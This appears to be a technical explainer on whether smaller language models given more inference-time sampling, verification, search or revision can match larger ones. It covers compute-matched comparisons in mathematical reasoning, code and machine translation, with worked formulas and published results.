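# Can a small language model with more sampling match a larger one? Inference-time scaling in mathematical reasoning and machine translation

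## How answers are sampled, chosen and paid for

Test-time scaling improves a language model's answers by spending more computation on each question, without further training. The older way to get better answers is to train a larger model. Because both take computation, researchers have compared them by giving a small model as much computation as a larger one uses, letting it write many answers or reason at greater length, and measuring which does better. Most of these tests come from mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Machine translation is harder to check because a sentence has many acceptable translations and no program can confirm that one of them is right.

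A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B" model has seven billion of them. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the draws concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens. Because the draws are random, a hundred runs on one question can give a hundred different attempts.

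Repeated sampling depends on that spread. *AgentTTS* (2025), a paper on dividing a computation budget among the stages of a task, includes a small test with a 3B model answering multi-step questions. At temperature 0.9 its score went from 0.66 with one sample to 0.78 with ten; at temperature 0.1 it stayed at 0.70. (The scores move in steps of 0.02, which suggests only 50 questions.)

Under the scaling laws for training, a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, its training data and its training computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that doubling the parameters cuts the error by only about 5 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, found that training computation is used most efficiently when parameters and training tokens grow in equal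 proportion.

### Many answers, or one longer answer

Extra computation at inference can go into many candidates, which the model samples independently and in parallel, or into one longer chain of reasoning before the final answer. The tokens in this chain are called thinking tokens, and an experimenter can force the chain to be longer or shorter, a technique known as budget forcing. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a single long chain leaves nothing to choose between, but a model that misreads the problem early has to notice and correct the mistake within the same chain. With independent candidates, the model starts again from the original problem each time. Tree search combines the two approaches by scoring unfinished answers and using the remaining computation to continue the promising ones.

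Drawing more samples helps only if a good one gets picked. The share of problems on which at least one of k candidates is correct is called coverage, or pass@k, and it is the highest accuracy that any rule for picking among those candidates can reach. Hariri and colleagues measured how far the usual rules fall below it. The model that did best with one answer per problem, a 30B reasoning model, got 75.6 percent of 120 competition problems right that way. With 80 candidates per problem, coverage was 91.7 percent, but taking the most frequent answer gave 78.3 percent. Picking the candidate with the highest average token probability, as assigned by the model itself, gave 65.8 percent, which is worse than generating a single answer.

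Three selection rules recur in the experiments.

- Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer. (It needs only a plurality, but the name has stuck. Many papers call it self-consistency.)
- Best-of-N returns the candidate that a separate scoring model, the verifier, rates highest.
- Score-weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

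Suppose a model samples six candidates. Three end in 12, and the verifier scores each of them 0.2. Two end in 15 and score 0.6 each, and one ends in 20 and scores 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, and best-of-N returns 20. Weighted voting returns 15, because its scores add up to 1.2, compared with 0.9 for 20 and 0.6 for 12.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, prove that majority voting converges on the model's single most probable answer as samples increase, so more votes don't help when that answer is wrong. Best-of-N takes the candidate with the highest verifier score. It can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely produces, but it can also pick a wrong one that the verifier scores too highly, and this becomes more likely as N grows. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compare the rules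 on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using a 32B generator. One answer per problem scored 51.9 percent. With 32 candidates, best-of-N scored 60.8, majority voting 66.6 and weighted voting 68.8. Their verifier had only 1.5B parameters, and best-of-N might have done better with a stronger one.

An outcome verifier gives one score to a finished solution. A process reward model (PRM) is a verifier that scores each step, so it can also guide a search before the solution is complete. Either type can be discriminative, which means it processes the text once and outputs a number, or generative, which means it writes a critique before giving its verdict.

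In translation, the verifier is a quality estimation (QE) model. It predicts the quality of a candidate translation from the candidate and the source sentence, without a reference translation. Voting is of little use in translation because two sampled translations of a long sentence are rarely identical. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) therefore use best-of-N in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, with KIWI22, a QE model with 0.5B parameters.

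### What an answer costs

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the network design behind these models, is matrix multiplication. For each token that the network processes, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The cost is therefore about

2 × parameters × tokens

floating-point operations (FLOPs), whether the network is reading the token or writing it. Kaplan and colleagues gave this estimate in 2020, along with a figure of 6 per parameter per token for training, where the backward pass costs about twice the forward one. It is still in use: *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates its inference costs the same way. In mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for any one token, only the active parameters count.

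The formula prices a matched-FLOPs comparison. Let the small model have W parameters and the large one M times as many. The prompt is P tokens long and an answer T tokens. One answer from the large model costs 2MW(P + T). The small model reads the prompt once, keeps the intermediate results, and reuses them for every candidate, so N candidates cost 2W(P + NT). Setting the two equal and cancelling 2W leaves P + NT = M(P + T), and hence

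N = M + (M − 1)P/T

This is the simplest case of a conversion that *AgentTTS* derives for models working on different tasks.

If the prompt is short relative to the answer, N is about equal to the size ratio, so a 7B model can draw 10 candidates with the compute a 70B model uses for one answer. Long prompts raise N considerably, because the large model uses M times as much compute to read them. One retrieval task in *AgentTTS* has prompts of 2,048 tokens and outputs of 128. On that task, a 7B model could draw 159 candidates for one answer from a 72B model, while the size ratio alone would allow 10. Translation falls between these cases, because the prompt holds an instruction and the whole source sentence. If the prompt is as long as the translation, a 14B model can draw nine candidates for one answer from a 72B model, instead of five.

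None of this pays for choosing. A verifier with V parameters that processes S tokens for each candidate adds 2VNS to the bill, which is how Tan and colleagues count their QE model. The exchange becomes

N = [M(P + T) − P] / [T + (V/W)S]

With prompts ignored and a verifier that reads each answer once, this shrinks to M/(1 + V/W). For a 7B generator against a single answer from a 70B model it gives:

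| How the candidates get checked | Candidates the 7B model may draw |
|---|---|
| Free check | 10 |
| 0.5B verifier | 9.3 |
| 1.5B verifier | 8.2 |
| 7B verifier | 5 |
| 7B verifier that also writes a critique as long as the answer | 3.3 |
| 70B verifier | 0.9 |

The value in the last row is less than one because a 70B verifier uses as much compute to read an answer as the 70B generator uses to write one. Large verifiers are a realistic case. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* observes that practitioners often choose verifiers smaller than the generator, but one of its own experiments pairs a 3B generator with a 7B PRM. By the formula, adding that PRM cuts the allowance against a 70B model from 23 candidates to 7.

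A verifier can also eliminate the advantage of long prompts. In the retrieval example, a 7B verifier that reprocesses the 2,048-token prompt with every candidate reduces the number of candidates from 159 to fewer than nine. If it stores the prompt as the generator does, the number falls only to about 71.

Montgomery and colleagues calculated the compute used for real answers. Generating 32 solutions with their 32B model took 2.0 × 10^16 FLOPs per problem. Scoring them with the 1.5B discriminative verifier added 2 percent. This is less than the 4.7 percent implied by the ratio of parameters, because they strip the reasoning from each solution before scoring it. A 32B generative verifier that checked each solution once added 3.1 × 10^16 FLOPs, more than generating the solutions took. On small budgets, that compute is better used to generate more solutions, because no verifier can pick a correct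 answer that the generator never wrote. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), which studies how to split a budget between solutions and written critiques, recommends increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of critiques per solution.

The formula leaves out the computation a transformer does when each new token attends to all the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. *AgentTTS* drops this term because it is typically under 1 percent of the total. The term matters more in long reasoning. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), it equals the computation in the network's feed-forward layers once the context reaches about three times the model's internal width, or some 12,000 tokens at a width of 4,096. The total attention computation for a text grows with the square of its length, so one chain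 of 20,000 tokens takes more computation than ten of 2,000, although the formula gives the same figure for both.

### What "match" can mean

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1B model can outscore a 405B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Such a claim can mean at least four things, depending on what the two models have in common besides the score.

The weakest version of the claim is that a small model with more sampling can match a larger one, regardless of how much compute it uses. Tan and colleagues claim that in translation, small models with enough candidates reach the quality of larger models that answer once, but "with more compute cost". This helps anyone whose hardware cannot hold the larger model, but it is not evidence that sampling uses less compute.

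A stronger claim is that the two models reach equal quality at equal inference FLOPs, which the exchange formula tests. Wu and colleagues fix a FLOPs budget per question and ask which combination of model size and selection rule makes the fewest errors. Whether the budget includes the verifier has to be checked case by case, and the table above shows how much the comparison can depend on it.

Inference FLOPs leave out the compute used to train the models, so a third version of the comparison equalizes the total of training and inference FLOPs. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compare a model with one 14 times larger in this way, using an exchange rate between training and inference compute that depends on how much text the model will produce over its lifetime. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens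 per parameter, derived from the Chinchilla work, and notes that developers now train small models far past it to reduce compute at inference. Chinchilla 70B was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and LLaMA-3 8B on roughly 1,900. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, LLaMA-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOPs to train and Chinchilla about 6 × 10^23, so the 8B model is the low-compute option only if training is ignored.

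The fourth version is equal time or equal memory, and FLOPs can mislead in either direction. On one graphics processor, Montgomery and colleagues needed 273 seconds to generate one answer with their 32B model and 1,434 seconds to generate 32, about five times as long, because the hardware processes candidates in batches. Memory depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on how many FLOPs a question takes. At two bytes per parameter, a 14B model needs 28 GB and a 72B model 144 GB (Tan and colleagues print 114, which looks like a slip). Prices partly reflect both time and memory. *AgentTTS* gives list prices from the hosting company Together AI of $0.30 per million tokens for a 7B model and $1.20 for a 72B model of the same family. One answer from the 72B model therefore takes about as many FLOPs as ten from the 7B model but costs as much as four.

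These comparisons also depend on how many answers the large model may sample. In most of the headline results it gives only one, which is its weakest configuration. Large models can gain from sampling too. For example, the 32B model that rose from 51.9 to 66.6 percent by voting over 32 candidates is the large model in a comparison with a 7B one. If the large model draws k candidates, the small one can draw Mk + (M − 1)P/T on the same budget, before counting the verifier, so it still gets more attempts. But the first attempts usually help most, so the small model may gain little from the extra ones.

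## Repeated sampling when answers can be checked: Large Language Monkeys

The value of extra attempts depends on how fast coverage grows with the number of candidates. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured this growth on five sets of problems, with up to 10,000 candidates per problem.

| Task | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 128 | The final answer matches the known one |
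| MATH, harder mathematics problems | 128 | The final answer matches the known one |
| MiniF2F-MATH, theorems to prove in the formal language Lean | 130 | Lean's proof checker accepts the proof |
| CodeContests, competitive programming | 140 | The program passes all the tests |
| SWE-bench Lite, issues from GitHub repositories | 300 | The edited code passes the repository's unit tests |

On the first four sets, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3 each generated 10,000 candidates per problem. SWE-bench Lite needs a longer context than those models support, so Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and made 250 attempts per issue, where each attempt was a full session of searching and editing the code. For MATH and CodeContests, they added Gemma 2B and 7B and eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B. They published the samples as the *Monkey Business* dataset, which later analyses have reused.

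Coverage rose in almost every case. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Llama-3 8B covered 82.9 percent of the MATH problems with 100 candidates and 98.4 percent with 10,000. Some of the sharpest gains came from the smallest models. Gemma 2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on CodeContests, and Pythia 160M went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH.

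That 57 percent may be inflated by lucky guesses. Many MATH answers are short numbers, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will get some of them right by chance. Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers from Llama-3 8B, and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent. But Llama-3 8B is a much stronger model than Pythia, and GSM8K is easier than MATH, so this is weak evidence about Pythia.

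### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a problem

Suppose a model gets a certain problem right with probability p on each attempt. The attempts are independent, so all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1 percent, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100 = 0.37, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 63 percent. With 300 attempts it is 95 percent. When p is small, the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so a problem with a p one hundred times smaller needs about one hundred times as many attempts to reach the same chance. At p = 0.01 percent, 100 attempts give a 1 percent chance, and reaching 63 percent takes 10,000 attempts.

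This curve is steep for any one hard problem, where a hundredfold increase in attempts takes the chance of success from about 10 percent to nearly 100. A benchmark mixes problems with very different values of p, so its average climbs much more slowly. For example, four problems with p of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent have an average coverage of 3 percent with one attempt, then 19, 43, 68 and 91 percent with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The average rises gradually because each tenfold increase in attempts mostly improves the chance of solving only one or two of the problems.

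Real benchmarks have the same spread. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates from the published samples that Llama-3 8B gets an average MATH problem right 27 percent of the time. If every problem had p = 27 percent, ten attempts would cover 96 percent of them. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that using the average p in the formula always overestimates coverage, because the formula is concave in p.

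Brown and colleagues found that a power law fits most of their coverage curves:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × N^(−b)

(Llama-3 8B on the Lean proofs is a visible exception.) This looks odd at first, since the failure rate on each single problem falls exponentially, which is far faster than any power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the number of problems with p close to zero. Suppose that near zero the density of problems follows C × p^(b−1). The share still unsolved after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over all problems. For large N only tiny values of p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^N is about e^(−Np). The average then works out to

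C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for a given b. When coverage is high, the unsolved share and −log(coverage) are nearly equal, which gives the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in N implies this kind of tail.

A small b means that many problems are nearly impossible. Ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a factor of 10 when b = 1, but only 1.6 when b = 0.2. The derivation also assumes that p is never exactly zero. No experiment can confirm this, because a problem with no success in 10,000 attempts may have p = 0.000001 or p = 0.

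### Training and the hard tail

Better training can thin this tail, up to a point. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives how far in a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. A linear predictor learns from noisy examples, and some inputs have much noisier targets than others. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target lands within a fixed tolerance of the prediction. (A language model has this the other way round, with a fixed answer and random attempts, but Levi shows that the exponent comes out the same.)

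After N attempts the share of failures falls as a power of N, and the exponent is the smaller of two numbers. One depends only on how many inputs are inherently noisy, so training does not change it. The other grows as the predictor's average error shrinks. A poorly trained predictor is far off on many inputs that are not especially noisy, and these behave like hard problems. More training data reduces their number, which steepens the coverage curve until only the inherently noisy inputs are left. Levi's rule for a fixed budget is therefore to put it into training while the curve is still steepening, and into attempts after that.

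In a small test, Levi fine-tuned a small T5 language model on 10 to 6,309 GSM8K questions with solutions from a larger model. The exponent rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, as predicted. The theory covers a linear model with a single numerical output and a perfect verifier. It also holds the difficulty of the task fixed, whereas a hard problem may be easier for a stronger language model. Levi only conjectures that the pattern carries over to large language models.

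### What this means for model size

On a hard problem, coverage depends on Np, the number of samples times the chance that each one is correct. At a fixed compute budget, N falls in proportion to the model's parameter count, so a model M times smaller has higher coverage if its p is more than 1/M of the larger model's. Llama-3 70B is 8.75 times the size of the 8B model, so on a problem that the 70B model solves in 10 percent of samples, the 8B model needs a p of just over 1.1 percent to match it.

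Brown and colleagues ran this comparison on whole benchmarks, letting both models sample repeatedly. The 8B model had higher coverage at every budget on GSM8K, MATH and the Lean proofs, while the 70B model had higher coverage at almost every budget on CodeContests. These budgets don't include checking the answers.

The Pythia family covers a wider range of sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a and b for seven of the models on MATH. We can use those values to calculate how many attempts each model needs to match 100 attempts by the 12B model, which cover about 47 percent of the problems. The last column ignores prompts.

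| Pythia model | Exponent b | Attempts needed | Attempts the same compute buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 0.370 | 100 | 100 |
| 6.9B | 0.348 | 150 | 170 |
| 2.8B | 0.336 | 160 | 430 |
| 1B | 0.315 | 550 | 1,200 |
| 410M | 0.286 | 1,100 | 2,900 |
| 160M | 0.280 | 2,400 | 7,500 |
| 70M | 0.194 | 200,000 | 17,000 |

Down to 160M, the smaller model reaches the same coverage with less compute, but the 70M model does much worse. The 200,000 attempts given for it are extrapolated well past the 10,000 in the data. It also does worse within the data, where its 10,000 attempts cover about 26 percent and the 12B model covers about 40 percent with the same compute. The fits are rough (for the 160M model they give 61 percent at 10,000 attempts, where Brown and colleagues measured 57), and lucky guesses probably inflate the smallest models' coverage.

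Brown and colleagues say that the curves within a model family have the same slope and differ only by a sideways shift. If so, a small model would need a constant multiple of a larger model's attempts to match it. This pattern doesn't hold at the small end of the range, where the exponent b is about half its value for the 12B model.

Guessing rarely succeeds on CodeContests, because a candidate has to be a working program. None of the Pythia models, including the 12B one, solved any problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data held too little code. Whatever the cause, when p is practically zero, 10,000 samples don't help, and neither would 100,000.

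Adding a second small model does little for the hard problems either, because small models tend to fail on the same ones. Iyengar finds that on 38 of the 128 MATH problems, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B both succeed less than 5 percent of the time. Mixing the two models adds 1.6 points to the success rate, compared with the 5 points it would add if their failures were independent.

Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with the same software tools around each model.

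| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

This comparison is between cheap and expensive models rather than small and large ones, and the expensive models get only one attempt. The result also depends on being able to tell which of the five attempts worked. Here the benchmark's own unit tests do that, and the same tests grade the final answer. A programmer with a new bug report usually has no such tests yet.

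### From coverage to delivered accuracy

Coverage equals delivered accuracy only if the check is perfect. Lean's proof checker comes close, but GSM8K and MATH have no automatic check without the answer key. For these, Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority voting, best-of-N and score-weighted voting, using an 8B verifier called ArmoRM for the last two. All three methods levelled off at around 100 candidates. Llama-3 8B's coverage on MATH climbed to 98.4 percent, but the largest accuracy gain from any method between 100 and 10,000 candidates was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

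So with 10,000 candidates, about 57 points of coverage did not turn into correct final answers. Hariri and colleagues found a gap of only 13 points, but they used a much stronger generator.

Voting can't pick out an answer that turns up once in a thousand samples, and a later comparison of Llemma 7B and 34B shows the same limit. The verifier's failure is less inevitable, given that most of the correct solutions contained valid reasoning for it to recognize. Its problem is wrong answers that look right. Iyengar gives a formula for the damage when a check accepts every correct candidate but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. However many candidates the model writes, its chance of delivering a correct answer can't exceed

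p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 27 percent and f = 1 percent, the ceiling is 97 percent. With p = 1 percent and the same check, it is 50 percent, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. A small model can make up for a low p with more attempts if the check is perfect, but when the check has a fixed error rate f, the ceiling depends only on p and more attempts do not raise it.

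Unit tests can also be wrong, either rejecting good programs or accepting bad ones. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave different results on the same code from one run to the next. On CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python reference solutions had tests that rejected a solution labeled correct. Rejecting a good program mostly means more attempts are needed. Accepting a bad one is worse, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much worse on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. It used each benchmark's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct.

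Programs from weaker models that passed the original tests failed the larger test set more often than those from stronger models. For some weak models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no number of attempts could make these models as accurate as GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted four points for delivering a faulty program and added one for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even when compute was free.

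Iyengar reports an apparently opposite trend, with HumanEval's original tests passing 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's faulty programs and 31 percent of GPT-4o's. Both findings can be true because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. GPT-4o's mistakes are subtle enough to pass the tests more often, but it makes far fewer of them.

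Verifiers have improved since ArmoRM, but not on every benchmark. Weaver scores candidate answers by combining many weak verifiers. Iyengar finds that picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates from a 70B model gets 86 to 93 percent right on MATH-500, while using language models as judges gets about 81 percent. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, picking by Weaver score gets about 43 percent, less than the 46 to 49 percent from a single call to one judge.

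## PaLM 2 against a model 14 times larger

Brown and colleagues gave every problem the same number of attempts, and in mathematics they had no good way to pick out the correct one. To address both limitations, Snell and colleagues trained a verifier specifically for Google's PaLM 2-S*, compared several ways of using a fixed amount of compute, and chose among them based on each question's difficulty. They then compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger, counting the compute for both training and running the models.

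The questions come from MATH, with 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. Snell and colleagues chose PaLM 2-S* because it could solve some of these problems but far from all. Its accuracy stayed below about 45 percent even at the largest budgets. That is low by current standards. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) reports 78 percent on the same 500 questions for a model with 1.5B parameters.

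### A verifier trained from rollouts

Earlier process reward models learned from people who marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. Snell and colleagues tried one such public dataset, but PaLM 2-S* could easily produce wrong answers that the resulting verifier rated highly. They suspect that the cause was a mismatch, since GPT-4 had written the solutions in the dataset. So they made the training data from PaLM 2-S* itself:

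1. PaLM 2-S* writes 16 solutions to each training question, with one step per line.
2. From the end of every step, it writes 16 continuations through to a final answer. These are the rollouts.
3. The share of rollouts that reach the known answer becomes the target for that step. If 4 of 16 do, the target is 0.25.
4. A copy of PaLM 2-S* learns to predict the target from the question and the steps so far.

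With ten steps per solution, this would take about 31 million rollouts, but they only have to be run once. The trained PRM estimates how likely PaLM 2-S* is to finish correctly from a given point, not whether the last step is valid, so a valid step towards a calculation that PaLM 2-S* usually gets wrong receives a low score.

Snell and colleagues score a finished solution using the PRM's score at the last step, which worked better than the lowest step score or the product of all the step scores. Although this uses the PRM as an outcome verifier, it beat a verifier trained only on finished solutions, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

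### Three ways to search

The simplest method is best-of-N, although Snell and colleagues choose among the N solutions by score-weighted voting, using the PRM's scores.

Beam search uses the PRM before the solutions are complete. For example, with a budget of 16 beams and a width of 4, PaLM 2-S* writes 16 different first steps, and the search keeps the 4 with the highest scores. PaLM 2-S* then writes 4 possible next steps for each of those, making 16 again. This repeats for up to 40 rounds or until the solutions end, and a weighted vote picks among the final 16. PaLM 2-S* writes 16 steps in each round, so generation takes about as much compute as writing 16 independent solutions.

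Lookahead search tries to score each step more accurately. Before scoring a step, PaLM 2-S* continues the solution for up to k more steps at temperature zero, and the search uses the score at the end of this continuation for the original step. This multiplies the compute needed for generation by k + 1, so 16 beams with a lookahead of three steps take as much compute as generating 64 solutions.

Beam search did clearly better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search, which optimizes the PRM's score hardest, generally did worst at the same budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to errors in the PRM's scores. The PRM gave high scores to some beam search solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and to others that were only one or two steps long. Best-of-N can have this problem too. In *Training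 Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), accuracy with a 6B verifier rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then fell.

### Training a model to revise its answers

The other approach changes the generator. Prompting a model to correct itself did little for mathematical reasoning at the time, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* to do it. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They chose the last wrong answer for how closely its text matched the correct answer, so that the model would learn to repair a mistake rather than start again. At test time, the model writes a series of answers, with up to four of its most recent ones in view each time.

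On average, the model became more accurate with each revision, even beyond the four it had seen in training. But the next revision turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones. This happened because every earlier answer in the training sequences was wrong, so the model had no examples of leaving a correct answer alone. Snell and colleagues therefore choose an answer from the whole chain instead of taking the last one, using either majority voting or a second verifier trained on the revision model's output.

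When the final answer was chosen this way, a chain of N revisions narrowly beat N independent answers from the same model. But when Snell and colleagues trained another version of the revision model with a simple form of reinforcement learning, longer chains made its accuracy substantially worse.

### Choosing the method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues define a question's difficulty by how often PaLM 2-S* answers it correctly. They sample 2,048 answers to each of the 500 test questions, then sort the questions by the share of correct answers into five bins of about 100. These bins were better than MATH's own difficulty levels at predicting which method would help. Because this "oracle" sorting needs the answer key, they also tried a "predicted" version that replaces the share of correct answers with the PRM's average score over the same samples.

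The bins explain why beam search and best-of-N look similar on average at large budgets:

| Difficulty | Beam search against best-of-N | Best use of 128 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bins 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search gets worse as the budget grows | One long chain |
| Bins 3 and 4 | Beam search is better | Several shorter chains |
| Bin 5 (hardest) | Neither makes much progress | Several shorter chains, with little gain |

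On easy questions, PaLM 2-S* already gets most answers right, so extra optimization helps little and is more likely to find a solution that the PRM overrates. On harder questions, the PRM can steer the search towards correct solutions that independent sampling would rarely reach. In the hardest bin, PaLM 2-S* almost never writes a correct answer, and neither search nor revision helped much. These questions correspond to the tail of near-zero p in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

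For each question, Snell and colleagues use whichever method did best in that question's bin at the given budget. They choose the method on one half of each bin and test it on the other, then swap, so they never test a choice on the questions used to make it. Each choice is based on about 50 questions, so some must be noisy.

The rule gives every question the same number of samples and changes only the method. With search, it nearly matched best-of-N, using 16 samples per question to best-of-N's 64. With revisions, it used 64 samples and beat best-of-N with 256. These are the best points on the curves, and at larger search budgets much of the gain disappeared when the bins came from the PRM's scores instead of the answer key.

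*Scaling test-time compute with open models*, Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction with public models, found larger gains from search. For Llama 3.2 1B, beam search with 16 beams matched best-of-N with 256 samples. Beam search again did worse than best-of-N on the easier questions. The search trees suggest that when one early step gets a high score, all the surviving beams descend from it, so the candidates end up nearly the same. Splitting the beams into independent groups helped on easy and medium questions at large budgets. The 1B model needed 32 beams to match Llama 3.1 8B answering normally, about four times as many as would use the same compute as the 8B model, even ignoring the PRM's compute.

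### The exchange rate with training compute

Suppose the small model has W parameters, trained on D tokens, and would use RD tokens to answer every question once over its lifetime, so that R is the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per training token and 2 per inference token, it takes 6WD FLOPs to train and 2WRD FLOPs to use. The larger model has M times the parameters and the same training data, so it takes M times as much compute for both.

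Let the small model multiply its inference compute by k. The totals are equal when

6WD + 2kWRD = M(6WD + 2WRD)

Dividing by 2WRD gives 3/R + k = 3M/R + M, and hence

k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

M is the size ratio from the matched-FLOPs comparison (ignoring prompts). The second term is the training compute saved by not building the larger model, divided by the number of questions the small model will answer. This term is huge if the small model answers few questions, and k falls towards M as it answers more.

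Snell and colleagues test three values of R. With M = 14, these values allow almost exactly 256, 64 and 16 times the compute. They probably chose them because their experiments had already covered those budgets. The table shows which model was more accurate when the small one used revisions and the best mix of chains for each bin.

| R | Compute allowed to the small model | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
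|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | Small | Small | Small |
| 0.79 | 63 times | Small | Small, by 3.5 percent | Large |
| 22 | 16 times | Small | Large | Large, by 37 percent |

(The percentages are relative, so a drop from 40 to 30 percent accuracy would count as 25.)

Search did worse than revisions. With search, the small model beat the larger one in three of the same nine combinations, by 2 to 19 percent, tied in one, and lost in five, by as much as 53 percent. So the claim that test-time compute can beat a 14 times larger model holds mainly for revisions, when the small model can already sometimes solve the questions or will see little use. The bottom row applies to a company serving millions of people, and Snell and colleagues say in their slides that extra test-time compute costs a lot when there are many users.

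### What the comparison left out

The largest omission is the compute needed to estimate how hard a question is, which Snell and colleagues say they left out for simplicity. Sampling 2,048 answers takes eight times the compute that even the most generous row of the table allows, and 130 times what the last row allows. Saving 48 samples by going from 64 to 16 can't make up for that. The preprint reasonably suggests that the same samples could also serve as the search, but anyone who has already drawn 2,048 answers might as well vote over them. The comparison with the larger model also uses the oracle bins, so the choice of method in the table depends on the answer key.

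The preprint did not count the verifier either. It measures budgets in answers from the generator and charges 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. The verifier is the same size as the generator, so it roughly doubles the bill. The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), corrects this by charging 4 FLOPs per parameter per inference token, which changes the formula to

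k = M + 1.5(M − 1)/R

The allowances of 258, 63 and 16 stay the same because the three values of R are now half as large, at 0.08, 0.40 and 11. The results in the table therefore apply to models used half as much as the preprint stated.

The corrected formula still has a flaw, because it also doubles the larger model's inference compute even though a single greedy answer needs no verifier. If only the small model's compute includes verification, the first term becomes M/2, and the allowances at the new values of R are 251, 56 and 9. The change is small in the first two rows, but in the third it cuts the small model's allowance by nearly half, which may eliminate its narrow advantage on easy questions.

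Even the doubling assumes the verifier reads each token once. In beam search, a PRM that rereads the whole partial solution after each of ten steps processes 5.5 times as many tokens as the generator wrote. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a formula for how often to call the verifier, which also affects total compute. With 4 beams, 4 branches from each and ten-step solutions, checking after every step means writing 160 steps and calling the verifier 160 times. Checking after every second step reduces this to 100 steps and 80 calls, but gives the search less guidance.

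Counting the compute used for verification can reverse a comparison. *When To Solve, When To Verify* tests a Llama 8B verifier that writes critiques. The verifier needs only a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to reach the same accuracy. But when the compute for the critiques is included, it needs 8 times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to gain 3.8 percent.

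Revisions also take compute that neither version of the paper counts. Each revision in a long chain has the four previous answers in its prompt. From the sixth answer on, the oldest one drops out, so the start of the prompt changes and the model can't reuse its stored results. It has to read four answers to write one. A chain of 64 answers then takes as much compute as 300 independent ones, more than the 256 parallel samples in the comparison above. Several short chains avoid most of this, but easy questions, where the small model wins most reliably, do best with one long chain.

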